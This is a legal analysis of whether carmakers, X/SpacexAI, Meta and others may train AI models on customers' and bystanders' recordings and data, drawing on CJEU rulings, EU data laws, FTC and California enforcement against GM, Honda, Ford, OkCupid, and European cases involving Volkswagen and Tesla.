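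The CJEU ruled on sharing data for commercial reasons in October 2024, in a case about the Dutch lawn tennis federation, KNLTB (C-621/22). In 2018 the federation had sold members' details to two sponsors, a seller of sports goods and a provider of lotteries and other games of chance. The sponsors used the details to phone members and send them offers. The Dutch data protection authority fined the federation €525,000. It argued that a legitimate interest had to be one the law itself protects, which would exclude a purely commercial one.

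The court rejected that argument and held that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is lawful. It was much stricter about whether the sharing was necessary. It would have been less intrusive for the federation to tell its members beforehand and ask whether they wanted their data passed on. The court also doubted that people who join a tennis club expect their details to reach a gambling company, and pointed to the risk of addiction. It left the final assessment to the Dutch judges.

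A carmaker could cite the ruling to argue that building a profitable model with its sister company is a legitimate interest, and add that the lab would never phone anyone. But if the car has a touchscreen, the carmaker can ask the owner before sharing a clip, much as the federation could have asked its members. It cannot ask people filmed in the street, so the dispute over their data would be about their expectations and the possible harm to them. A woman filmed leaving a clinic has even less reason to expect the transfer than the federation's tennis players did.

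### Working for the carmaker or for itself

The carmaker does not need an additional legal basis if the sister company is only a processor, meaning it handles personal data on the carmaker's behalf. For example, a lab would be a processor if it labeled the carmaker's clips, trained the carmaker's lane detector and then returned or deleted the clips. The two companies need a contract that binds the lab to the carmaker's documented instructions.

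Under Article 28(10), a processor that itself decides the purposes of processing counts as a controller for that processing and is responsible for it. If the lab trained its own general model on the clips, it would clearly become a controller for that training.

A lab could also move gradually from working for the carmaker to working for itself. It might start by adapting a copy of its general model for the carmaker's cars. While the copy serves only the carmaker, the lab can reasonably say it is following instructions. If it then builds the copy's improvements into the general model, or keeps the clips to test its next version, it is using the data for its own purposes. A contract could forbid both, but a carmaker has less reason to police a sister company than an outside supplier, because the same owner profits either way.

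The two companies may instead decide together to build a model that serves both. They are then joint controllers under the GDPR. They must agree on which of them handles each GDPR duty, and a person can exercise their rights against either company.

### When the companies merge

In many takeovers, the buyer acquires a company's shares and the company continues to exist. If the carmaker's parent buys a lab this way, the lab is still a separate company, so sending it a clip is still a disclosure and requires the same legal steps as before.

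If the carmaker and the lab merge into one legal entity, the carmaker no longer discloses the data to another company, but the purpose for which it collected the clips stays the same. Digi copied its customers' data within a single company, and the CJEU still compared the new purpose with the original one. A merged carmaker and lab would likewise need to justify training a chatbot on clips that owners had agreed to share for better driving software.

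The practical effect is probably larger than the legal one. Two companies need a contract and a way to send the data, and staff at either one might object, while an engineer inside a single company may only need access to a folder.

When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, the head of the US Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau also warned both companies that WhatsApp's existing privacy promises would still bind it after the takeover.

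### X's posts and Grok

The best-documented case of a company using its users' data to train an affiliated lab's general model involves posts on the social network X. In 2024, Elon Musk controlled both X and xAI (now SpacexAI), which were separate companies. X's Irish company was the controller of European users' posts, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervised X for the whole EU.

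In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court over X's use of public posts to train Grok, the first time it had used this urgent power as lead regulator. The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) reported that X agreed to suspend its processing of posts it had used for this purpose between 7 May and 1 August. Ms Justice Reynolds observed that X seemed to accept that extra protections were necessary, yet had introduced them months after the processing began and not for all users at once.

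The court case ended in September, when X made its undertaking permanent (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The same day, the DPC asked the EDPB for the guidance that became Opinion 28/2024.

Switzerland's data protection commissioner, the FDPIC, was satisfied more easily. Its *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025) reports that X introduced an opt-out on 16 July 2024, ten weeks after the start of the period covered by the Irish undertaking. The FDPIC concluded that the opt-out complied with Swiss law and that users shared responsibility for managing their own data. The investigation was informal and preliminary, and Swiss law generally lets private companies process personal data without a specific legal basis, so the finding is weak evidence on whether the same opt-out is enough under the GDPR.

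In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully processed Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models and had been open about doing so. xAI had bought X two weeks earlier. The DPC did not give the purchase as a reason for the inquiry, though The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* suggested that it may have been one. X's earlier undertaking covered only posts processed during a three-month period, so training on other posts would not necessarily have broken it, although The Decoder described it as a promise to stop the practice permanently.

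The DPC has not announced a decision, 20 months after opening the inquiry. A finding against X could help define when a company may supply an affiliated lab with its users' data. That finding would concern posts that people chose to publish, so a carmaker that supplied private footage could expect treatment at least as strict.

X has changed owners twice since 2024, but the same Irish company is still responsible for the posts. SpaceX bought xAI, which owned X, in February 2026. Later that month the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry, into sexualised images that people had apparently made with Grok, and addressed it to that Irish company.

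Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has moved on to data that AI agents collect. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, reported that X had trained AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X suspended the practice in November at the DPC's request. On 4 December, the DPC said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train on private messages reached through such agents but had now committed not to. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because it intrudes on people who never used the agent. Passengers whose conversations are recorded by a car's microphone could make a similar argument.

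### Tesla, SpaceX and the word "affiliate"

SpaceX now owns X, Starlink and SpacexAI. Starlink's policy allows AI training on customers' personal information, but in the EU, common ownership alone would not allow Starlink's operating company to give that information to SpacexAI.

Tesla is outside the SpaceX group. It invested $2 billion in xAI, and SpaceX's takeover of xAI converted that stake into about 19 million SpaceX shares, less than 1% of the company. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* reports these figures from SpaceX's May 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. xAI also bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mostly batteries for its data centres.

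Tesla's privacy notice lets it share customers' personal data with affiliates, which it defines as companies that Tesla owns or controls, "or where we have a substantial ownership interest". Tesla neither owns nor controls SpaceX, and its stake is less than 1% of the company. Tesla could argue that the stake is substantial because it cost $2 billion, but "substantial ownership interest" more naturally refers to the share of the company owned. The definition also doesn't mention companies that Tesla's chief executive controls. Under the definition's ordinary meaning, then, SpacexAI is not a Tesla affiliate.

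Even if it were, the notice would not clearly permit training general-purpose models. Tesla says it may share data with affiliates "to develop new and improve existing products and services", but elsewhere describes affiliates as working on Tesla's behalf. Its rule that companies performing services for Tesla may not reuse personal data therefore seems to cover affiliates too.

Other parts of the notice give Tesla easier ways to share data. Tesla may give information to a third party in connection with a merger, a sale or a joint venture. Its clause on non-personal information has no list of permitted recipients, so if fleet-learning clips count as non-personal, it hardly matters whether SpacexAI is an affiliate.

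These routes could become relevant to Macrohard, an AI system that SpaceX says it is developing with Tesla to do office work on a computer. As of the May filing, the companies had not agreed on financial terms or on who would own the intellectual property. If they set up a joint venture for it, Tesla could cite the joint-venture wording when sharing data. However, street footage would be of little use for training software to do office work.

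A merger would have had a greater effect. In October, Musk argued that combining Tesla and SpaceX would deepen their cooperation on robotics, software and other things, according to Rao and Hoffman. Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, reported that both companies announced the end of negotiations on 7 December after they could not agree on a price and other terms. Tesla dissolved its negotiating committee. Berkowitz cautioned that the announcement might be a bargaining move, since Musk controls both companies, and one analyst still thought a deal possible.

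No public document shows that Tesla has transferred footage from customers' cars to SpacexAI or agreed to do so. SpacexAI does receive what drivers say to Grok. The shareholding, the battery sales and Musk's control of both companies show that the two could easily arrange a transfer of footage, but they are not evidence of one.

### OkCupid's photos and its founders' investment

Definitions such as Tesla's matter legally in the US, because the FTC can treat a company that shares data outside them as having deceived its customers. In the OkCupid case, the tie between the companies was personal, as the dating service gave users' photos to Clarifai, a company its founders had invested in. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that in September 2014 Clarifai's chief executive emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for large sets of photos. OkCupid's president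 and chief technology officer helped to arrange the transfer, which also included each user's location and demographic details.

Clarifai paid nothing for the photos and did no work for OkCupid in return. The companies signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on how Clarifai could use the photos.

OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and other companies in its "family of businesses", but Clarifai was none of these. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its parent, Match, spent years concealing the transfer, including by denying to users that OkCupid had released their data to Clarifai.

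The parties proposed a settlement in March 2026, almost 12 years after the transfer. According to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026), the settlement prohibits the companies from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the photos. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that it also deleted the facial-recognition models trained on them.

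If Match had owned Clarifai, the same transfer might have fitted the "family of businesses" wording, and the FTC would have needed a different argument, even though users would have been no better informed. Ownership would not have made this difference under the GDPR, which requires a legal basis even for transfers within a corporate group.

Musk's link to Tesla and SpacexAI is more like the founders' link to OkCupid and Clarifai than a parent's ownership of a subsidiary. If Tesla gave customers' personal data to SpacexAI to train SpacexAI's own models, the FTC could make much the same case against Tesla. The comparison is weaker for clips that no longer identify the owner, because Tesla has reserved broad rights to share non-personal information.

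### The Data Act and non-personal data

The EU's Data Act limits what a maker can do with non-personal data as well. Most of its rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Under Article 4(13), a company that holds readily available non-personal data from a connected product may use it only under a contract with the user. Article 4(14) prohibits the company from passing non-personal product data to third parties for any purpose other than fulfilling that contract.

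These rules conflict with Tesla's "any purpose" clause. If a clip can still identify someone, the GDPR applies. If the clip is non-personal data, Tesla needs a contract with the user that covers the use, and may give the clip to SpacexAI only to fulfil that contract. A privacy notice that Tesla can change on its own is a doubtful substitute for such a contract.

A carmaker could argue that it only needs to put AI training in the contract. The Data Act's preamble accepts developing new products as a purpose, provided that the company makes this clear to the user. It is less certain that giving clips to a separate lab could ever count as fulfilling a contract about a car, and the CJEU has not ruled on the question. The law may therefore do more to make carmakers disclose such plans than to prevent them.

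It also excludes content that users record themselves, such as photos and films. This probably covers a holiday video taken with smart glasses, but it fits a fleet-learning clip poorly because the car's software, not the driver, chooses what to film.

Meta's disclosure for the app linked to its glasses shows how broadly a company can describe its purposes. Meta (2025) lists improving its products, including advertising, and research "for social good". It also includes any other lawful purpose that is "necessary from time to time". Meta states that its Irish company shares the information it collects with the other Meta companies.

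Tesla sets much stricter terms for companies that receive data at an owner's request than it sets for itself. These companies, which could include outside labs, may not use the data for unrelated product development, pass it to their affiliates without the user's agreement, or create models from it outside the agreed scope. Some of these limits come from the Data Act. Tesla's disclosure contains no matching promise about its own use, so an owner who wants to know whether Tesla may train a general model on the data has to interpret its privacy notice.

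### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to a few large platform companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs the user's consent to combine personal data from a designated service, such as Instagram or Google Search, with personal data from its other services. It also needs consent to use personal data from a designated service in services it provides separately, or to use personal data from those services in the designated one. The gatekeeper must offer the user a specific choice, and the consent must meet the GDPR's standard. It cannot rely on legitimate interests or on its contract with the user instead.

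The DMA treats all companies under common control as one undertaking, so moving data to a sister company does not avoid the ban. Meta would need consent to combine recordings from its glasses with someone's Instagram activity. Alphabet would need consent to combine data about a rider from Waymo, its robotaxi company, with that person's Google searches.

It is disputed whether training a single model on data from several services counts as combining that data. The Cologne court that refused to stop Meta's AI training thought it did not, because Meta was not linking data about the same user across services. But the ban on using one service's data in a separate service does not depend on such a link. Meta would be using data in this way if it trained a stand-alone chatbot on Instagram posts. Meta could answer that its assistant is built into its apps and is not a separate service.

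Gatekeepers also cannot receive data under the Data Act's sharing rules, so a car owner could not use those rules to have the carmaker send the car's data to Google.

The DMA did not restrict X's use of posts to train Grok in 2024, because the Commission had not designated X as a gatekeeper. That October, the Commission decided not to designate X because it found that X was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

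## What have courts and regulators decided about carmakers' data?

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a carmaker may train a general-purpose AI model on its customers' data. Cases against carmakers have mostly concerned selling data, failing to tell people about it, or making it hard for customers to refuse. Some of the decisions are relevant to AI training, and the orders against General Motors (GM) contain an exception that could permit such training. Most of the American cases ended in settlements, so no judge has ruled on the allegations, and the terms do not bind other carmakers.

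### General Motors and OnStar

Smart Driver, a feature of GM's OnStar service, recorded hard braking, rapid acceleration, speeding, seat-belt use, late-night driving and trip times. OnStar also collected precise location, and from 2019 GM attached an ID that linked the location data to a vehicle, according to Oregon's complaint, as reported in *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026). The states' case concerned nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

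GM told customers that Smart Driver would help them drive more safely. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026) says GM also promised not to share the data with insurers without permission. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), GM's privacy notice for Californians said the company did not sell behaviour or location data.

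Many drivers never knowingly chose Smart Driver. One sign-up process covered both it and OnStar, and most customers went through it at a dealership. Dealership staff allegedly earned bonuses for enrolling customers, and GM allegedly ranked dealerships by their enrolment numbers (Smalley, 2026, *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*). Michigan's attorney general alleged that staff often accepted the terms without the customer's knowledge (Walford, 2026, *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*). GM also wrongly told more than 370,000 enrolled drivers that they were not enrolled. It later removed them from the programme without telling them, but allegedly did not withdraw their data from the brokers and insurers.

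GM sold the data to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, which used it to rate drivers for insurers. GM earned about $20 million from these sales nationwide. Oregon says the sales began in 2015 and California says 2020, and the settlements did not resolve the difference. GM also licensed location data to Wejo, a British connected-car data company. When Jacobs Engineering bought Wejo's assets in January 2024, it signed its own licence with GM.

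GM gave LexisNexis the location of each car when the driver switched off the ignition, which showed where people parked. LexisNexis did not use this information in its ratings. GM's contract with Verisk barred GM from sending precise location. When California's investigators asked why the two brokers received different data, GM said only that the contracts required it.

When California's privacy regulator asked GM in 2023 how it used driving data, GM did not mention the two brokers it was selling the data to. GM stopped the sales after The New York Times revealed them in March 2024. By then, some drivers had seen their insurance premiums rise. Drivers would be much less likely to notice if a carmaker gave their data to an AI lab, because their bills would not change.

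| Authority | Stage reached | Payment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Final order, January 2026 | None | No disclosure to consumer reporting agencies for five years; express consent for most other uses, for 20 years |
| California | Court judgment, May 2026 | $12.75 million | Similar five-year ban, unless the customer consents; yearly privacy reports |
| 35 other states and the District of Columbia | Settlement, October 2026 | $220 million | Express consent; limits on collection; independent audits of dealership sign-ups |
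| Texas | Lawsuit filed in 2024, still under way in late October 2026 | Seeks up to $10,000 per violation | Seeks deletion of the data |

GM did not admit wrongdoing in any of the settlements. They will cost it $232.75 million, more than 11 times what it earned from the brokers. The Texas Attorney General alleges that GM unlawfully sold the driving data of more than 1.5 million Texans. He wants a jury to decide the case, so it could be the first of these cases in which a court makes findings about what GM did.

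#### The exception for developing technology

The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires GM, when asking for consent, to explain each purpose for the data separately from its privacy policy and to tell customers which outside companies will receive it. Each unrelated service needs its own consent. GM may not make a car or service worse for customers who refuse, unless the feature technically needs the data. Under these rules, a customer's consent to OnStar would not cover using their data to train a chatbot.

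But GM does not need consent to use the data for research or to "develop products, services, or technology", as long as the purpose is not marketing. Although the order does not mention AI, GM could argue that building a general model is developing technology. The FTC could reply that the order lists this exception with others for warranty repairs, recalls and diagnostics, which suggests it is meant for work on GM's own products. GM has the better argument on the text, because nothing in the exception limits "technology" to cars.

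Under the order, a US AI lab that GM controls would be an affiliate, so GM could give it identifiable driving data for product development. A lab that GM doesn't control would be a third party. GM could give it only de-identified data for that purpose, and would have to prohibit it from re-identifying anyone. If Tesla were subject to the same order, SpacexAI would be a third party.

The consent rules in the FTC's order against GM cover location and driving events, such as hard braking, but not camera footage. The order's ban on misrepresentation covers any information from a vehicle that GM can link to a customer. The FTC could act if GM told owners that it used such footage only for driving software and then trained a chatbot on it.

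Customers can also refuse OnStar altogether. GM must then let them turn off remote collection of all data, apart from what it needs to respond to calls for help, fix safety problems or deliver software updates. Turning off collection would keep their future data out of AI training.

The order requires GM to delete old driving data within 180 days, but allows it to keep what it needs to develop products. The order does not mention models that GM may already have trained on the data, although regulators have ordered companies to delete models in other cases.

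The five-year ban would do little to stop AI training because it only bars GM from sharing data with consumer reporting agencies. In response to comments on the draft, the FTC said the ban was appropriate because of GM's misrepresentations. It also said drivers who want insurance discounts can still send their data directly to insurers.

#### California's argument about purpose

California's complaint against GM is the most relevant to training general-purpose models. It alleged that GM collected data to provide OnStar and then used it for an unrelated service that rated drivers for insurers. The attorney general compared this to the state regulator's example of a company that uses cloud storage data to develop facial recognition. He argued that the new purpose would probably have been incompatible with the original one even if GM had disclosed the sales. He could make the same argument against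 a carmaker that used driving data to train a model for the public.

The complaint also alleged that GM had kept driving data for years after OnStar stopped needing it. The lawsuit was the first to enforce California's data minimisation rule, which limits companies to the data reasonably necessary for a permitted purpose. The rule was easy to apply to parking locations, which even the buyer did not use. Applying it to AI training would be harder, since a general model can learn something from almost any data. The outcome would depend on how broadly the company could define its purpose.

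Arndt-Johnson (2026), in *GM Privacy Penalty Signals A Change In Calif. Enforcement*, interprets the case as a shift from judging what companies disclose to judging how they use data. The complaint supports that interpretation, but GM had also denied selling the data, so California had a strong case on disclosure alone. A case against a carmaker that openly announced AI training would better test whether the state will restrict uses that companies disclose.

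The Napa Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026), which the parties agreed to, repeats the FTC's exception for product development almost word for word. But it also requires GM to comply with California's limits on the purposes for which companies can use personal data, and leaves in force any law that gives customers more protection. The exception might therefore let GM train a general model without the consent that the judgment otherwise requires, but the training might still break California's rule on customers' reasonable expectations.

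Regulators might not learn from GM's yearly reports how it uses data for product development, because the judgment lets GM limit those reports to activities that need consent, and product development does not.

### Honda and Ford

California's privacy regulator, now known as CalPrivacy, announced a review of connected-car makers in July 2023. Its first two fines were for obstacles customers faced when they tried to exercise their rights.

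Honda required Californians to provide too much personal information to make requests such as opting out of the sale of their data, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025). Its online privacy tool did not present customers' choices equally. Honda also shared personal information with advertising technology companies but could not produce contracts with the privacy terms the law requires. It agreed to pay $632,500 and simplify the request process.

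A carmaker can't assume that its fine would grow in proportion to the number of customers whose data it used. Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* reports that $382,500 of Honda's fine related to 153 people, at $2,500 each. GM sold data on hundreds of thousands of Californians and paid $12.75 million. At Honda's rate, it would have paid $500 million for even 200,000 people.

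Ford made customers verify their email address before they could opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, including data from connected-vehicle services. It ignored requests from people who did not complete this step. Bloomberg Government's *Ford Fined in California Privacy Agency Connected Car Probe* (2026) dates the practice from July 2023 to March 2024. CalPrivacy's *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine for Adding Unnecessary Friction* (2026) announced a $375,703 fine and a requirement that Ford make opting out easy. Ford has since processed the requests it had ignored.

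Both decisions would be relevant if a carmaker sold data to an AI lab. California's definition of a sale includes exchanging data for something valuable other than money, such as cheaper access to the lab's models. Customers could opt out of such a sale, and the carmaker would have to make opting out easy. Starlink's contradictory instructions about its AI training box could get it into trouble on the same grounds.

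The right to opt out of sales would not help customers if the carmaker trained its own model. It might not help if a sister company trained the model either, since California can treat companies that share control, branding and customers' data as one business. Customers would then have to rely on the rule about reasonable expectations.

### Volkswagen's test car

Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner fined Volkswagen €1.1 million in July 2022 over a test car that filmed the traffic around it to test and train a driver-assistance system designed to prevent accidents. Austrian police had stopped the car near Salzburg in 2019 after noticing unusual equipment on its body.

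The people filmed in the street were not Volkswagen's customers and had not been told about the recording. The car should have carried signs with a camera symbol and details of who was recording and why, but the signs were missing. Volkswagen had no data processing contract with the company that carried out the test drives. It had also not done the privacy risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, and its records did not explain its security measures.

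The commissioner did not object to the test drives or to using the footage to improve driver assistance. She considered the breaches minor. Volkswagen cooperated, corrected them quickly and accepted the fine.

The Volkswagen decision is the closest to AI training, because the company was collecting street footage to train software. It suggests that the GDPR can permit such training when the purpose is road safety and the company follows the rules on notice, contracts and risk assessment. The same rules would apply to training a general-purpose model, and the risk assessment would have to consider whether the model could reproduce faces or places.

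The commissioner's acceptance of Volkswagen's purpose would not extend to training a public chatbot, which does not prevent accidents as a driver-assistance system does. She also did not have to decide whether Volkswagen could use the footage for a new purpose, because it had collected the footage to develop its driver-assistance system.

### Tesla's Sentry Mode

The Dutch data protection authority investigated Sentry Mode, Tesla's security feature for parked cars. The cars had been filming everyone who came near them, usually without those people knowing, and keeping the footage for up to an hour. Depending on where the owner parked, the cameras could also see into people's homes.

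The authority closed the investigation in February 2023 without a fine, after Tesla changed the software. By default, a car now reacts only when someone touches it and no longer starts filming automatically. If the owner turns on recording, the car flashes its headlights to warn people and keeps no more than ten minutes of footage. The footage stays in the car unless the owner shares it.

The authority held that the owner, not Tesla, was legally responsible for the recordings. This makes sense while the footage stays in the car and the owner decides what to do with it. If Tesla took the footage to train a model, it would become a controller, so the decision does not support its use of Sentry Mode recordings in AI training. Tesla says it does not receive these recordings.

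The outcome also shows that a regulator can change what millions of cameras record without imposing a penalty. Making recordings shorter and storing them in the car leaves less footage that anyone could later repurpose.

### The clips that Tesla's staff shared

In April 2023, Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees described clips of crashes, road rage and a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had promised customers that the recordings were anonymous, but several former employees said their work software could show where a recording had been made.

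Tesla employed people to label customers' clips for its driving software, so the case is evidence that it trained that software on them. Reuters did not report that Tesla had used the clips for a general model. The case also shows that a clip can harm someone's privacy before any model trains on it.

Henry Yeh, a Tesla owner in San Francisco, filed a proposed class action the day after the report. Tesla relied on the arbitration clause in its sales agreement, and the case does not appear to have produced a public ruling on whether the sharing was lawful. Arbitration is private and sets no precedent, so similar clauses could also keep courts from deciding whether carmakers may use customers' clips for AI.

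### What would carry over to a general model

The reasoning about deception would carry over most easily to AI training. The FTC has already used it against OkCupid, whose photos went to an AI company, so it would not matter whether a carmaker's data went to an AI lab or a data broker. A regulator would first need evidence of the transfer.

Arguments about harm would be weaker against AI training. Some drivers paid more for insurance because GM sold their data, a loss that a regulator can measure. A clip used to train a general model might never have a noticeable effect on the person in it. In US law, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, so the FTC would usually find it easier to accuse a carmaker of deception than of unfairness. EU regulators would not need to show a financial loss.

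The product-development exceptions in the GM orders give carmakers only weak support for arguing that American regulators accept the use of customers' data to train general-purpose models. The exceptions are terms of negotiated settlements with one company about braking and location data, and nothing in the orders suggests that anyone considered general-purpose models when drafting them.

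## What rights do people have who are recorded but never bought the product?

A woman and child filmed by a car outside a clinic have the same rights under the GDPR as the car's owner. The law protects anyone who can be identified from the data, whether or not they bought anything. Most of those rights are hard to use when the company does not know who the person is and the person has no account or settings to change.

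A carmaker can't rely on consent to train on footage of a passer-by. It would have to explain the training to her and get her agreement before the car filmed her, then be able to find her clips again if she withdrew. The driver can't agree for her, and walking down a street is not the clear act that consent requires. In a statement on smart glasses adopted in October 2026, the EDPB described consent from non-users as difficult to obtain (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*).

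That leaves legitimate interests as the most likely legal basis, which the board called "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training. The statement is preliminary, names no manufacturer and binds no company, but the regulators who adopted it would handle a bystander's complaint.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity". If this exemption covered everyone who films a street with their own camera, bystanders would often have no claim against the person filming.

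The leading case is *Ryneš*, decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR. After attacks on his home, František Ryneš put up a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. The recordings led police to two suspects, one of whom argued that the filming was unlawful. The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014) held that data protection law applied because the camera covered the public footpath, but that judges could consider Ryneš's interest in protecting his family and property.

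Lawyers disagree about how far the *Ryneš* ruling reaches. Woods (2014), a law professor, wrote the day after the ruling that it could extend beyond fixed cameras to other recording devices that private individuals use in public. The law firm Noerr, in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, argues that *Ryneš* concerned fixed, continuous and indiscriminate surveillance, whereas someone who films a holiday memory with smart glasses has a private purpose wherever they are. The EDPB takes a middle position, treating a wearer who films family or friends as exempt but one who posts the video on a public account or films for work as a controller.

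This dispute matters less for AI training, because the exemption protects only the person filming. Recital 18 of the GDPR states that the regulation applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. A father who films his daughter's birthday party may be exempt, but a company that trains a model on the recording is not.

### Who answers for the recording

Companies can still try to make the wearer responsible. Sunglass Hut tells its staff that users of Meta's glasses must get people's consent before filming them, although it also names Meta as the data controller. The EDPB says that neither the producer nor the provider of a linked app can pass its obligations to users, and that both must keep any new processing compatible with the original purpose. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in a September 2026 report on the glasses that wearers are responsible too,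 according to PPC Land.

An earlier CJEU ruling, *Fashion ID* (2019), suggests how to divide the responsibility. A shop's website included Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, a wearer who is not exempt would be responsible for photographing a stranger and sharing the picture with Meta AI, and Meta alone would be responsible for training on it.

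The case against the carmaker is simpler because its software selects which moments to film and send, and its engineers decide how to use the clips. The driver has done little more than switch on a setting.

### The duty to tell people

In December 2025 the CJEU ruled on what companies must tell people they film. The case concerned a Stockholm transport company whose ticket inspectors wore body cameras. According to Pingen (2026), in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, the cameras recorded images and sound throughout a shift and overwrote the footage after a short period unless someone saved it. A car that saves footage from the seconds around a near miss does something similar.

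The Swedish privacy authority fined the company, partly for giving passengers too little information. The company argued that it had collected the data indirectly, which would have given it more time to inform them and more exceptions to that duty. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-422/24* (2025) rejected that argument. Observing people counts as collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing and are unaware of it, so the company must inform them immediately. It can put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easily accessible.

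Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a company that gets personal data from another source need not inform people individually if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Article 13, which governs direct collection, contains no such exception, so carmakers could lose their best excuse for not informing the people their cars record if it applies. The carmaker's own software operates the camera, which makes the car more like a body camera worn by a company's inspector than like an independent supplier, though a carmaker might argue that the customer's car is another source.

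The sister company that receives the archive could more easily claim the Article 14 exception and publish a general notice online, because it gets the clips from another source. The woman may therefore have a weaker right to hear from the company that trains a model on her image than from the one that filmed her.

### Objecting without a name

Under the GDPR, anyone can object to processing based on legitimate interests, for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Article 11 makes it harder for bystanders to use their GDPR rights. A company that doesn't need to know who people are does not have to collect more data to identify them just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, that person loses the rights of access, correction and deletion unless they supply information that identifies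 them. Article 11 does not mention the right to object, but Article 12(2) lets a company refuse objections on the same ground.

Tesla relies on a similar argument in its notice to people filmed by its marked test cars. The notice lists their rights, including the right to object, but Tesla adds that it does not collect the data in a way that identifies individuals and that these rights "may therefore be limited". The notice also lets Tesla share the footage with affiliates, though Tesla says the sole purpose is to help its products tell objects apart.

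Article 11 of the GDPR is sensible, because without it a carmaker might have to run facial recognition over its whole archive to answer one request. A woman filmed by a car could instead give the date, the street and a description of her coat, which would help if the carmaker had kept the time and place of each clip. If it had removed them to protect the car's owner, it could not search for her this way.

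A maker that builds facial recognition would find it much harder to claim that it cannot identify people. WIRED reported in June 2026 that Meta had added face-recognition code to its glasses software (Mehrotra and Cameron, 2026). According to Rijo, Hamburg's investigators later found face-related tables in the Meta AI app, but the tables were empty. Sunglass Hut tells its staff in a guide that the glasses have no facial recognition.

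The Digital Omnibus may not make objecting any easier. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that the member states' version drops the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. Bystanders could rarely have used that right, so they would lose less than account holders. But without it, regulators could not require companies to give bystanders a workable way to object unconditionally.

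### The clinic behind her

The clip shows the woman leaving a clinic, though it contains no medical records. The CJEU has taken a broad view of data that reveals something sensitive indirectly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. If the clip is health data, the carmaker cannot rely on legitimate interests alone and also needs an exception to the ban in Article 9. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but leaving a clinic in daylight hardly counts as doing so.

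The carmaker could cite the EDPB's 2019 guidelines on video, under which footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically sensitive but becomes so when the controller uses it to infer something about the person's health. A lane detector makes no such inference, but preparing the clip for a general model might involve one, because labelling software could write the inference into a caption such as "a woman and child leave a children's cancer clinic".

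The EDPB has signalled a stricter line on sensitive data than the Cologne court took in the Meta case. According to Europrivacy, the EDPB's draft guidelines, open for comment until 30 October 2026, state that there is no general exemption from Article 9.

### What reviewers of Meta's footage saw

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into how workers in Nairobi, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, labelled recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The footage they labelled included people using the toilet, undressing, having sex and watching pornography, as well as banking details. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker told the reporters (Fortune, 2026). Another thought the people in some videos did not know that the glasses were recording (quoted in Daring Fireball, *Low-Wage Contractors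 in Kenya See What Users See*, 2026).

Workers also read transcripts to check whether the assistant had answered wearers' questions correctly, according to *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* (Ticong, 2026). Meta told the BBC that it filters the data before contractors see it, for example by blurring faces. Sources in the investigation said the blurring sometimes failed.

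This is the best evidence so far that recordings from a consumer product reach the people who help train its maker's AI. Meta accepts that it reviews such data to improve its products. The reports don't establish which model the labelled footage trained, so they don't prove that it helped train a general model outside the glasses. The household exemption still offers bystanders little comfort, because some of the footage came from bedrooms and bathrooms and sometimes showed people other than the wearer undressing.

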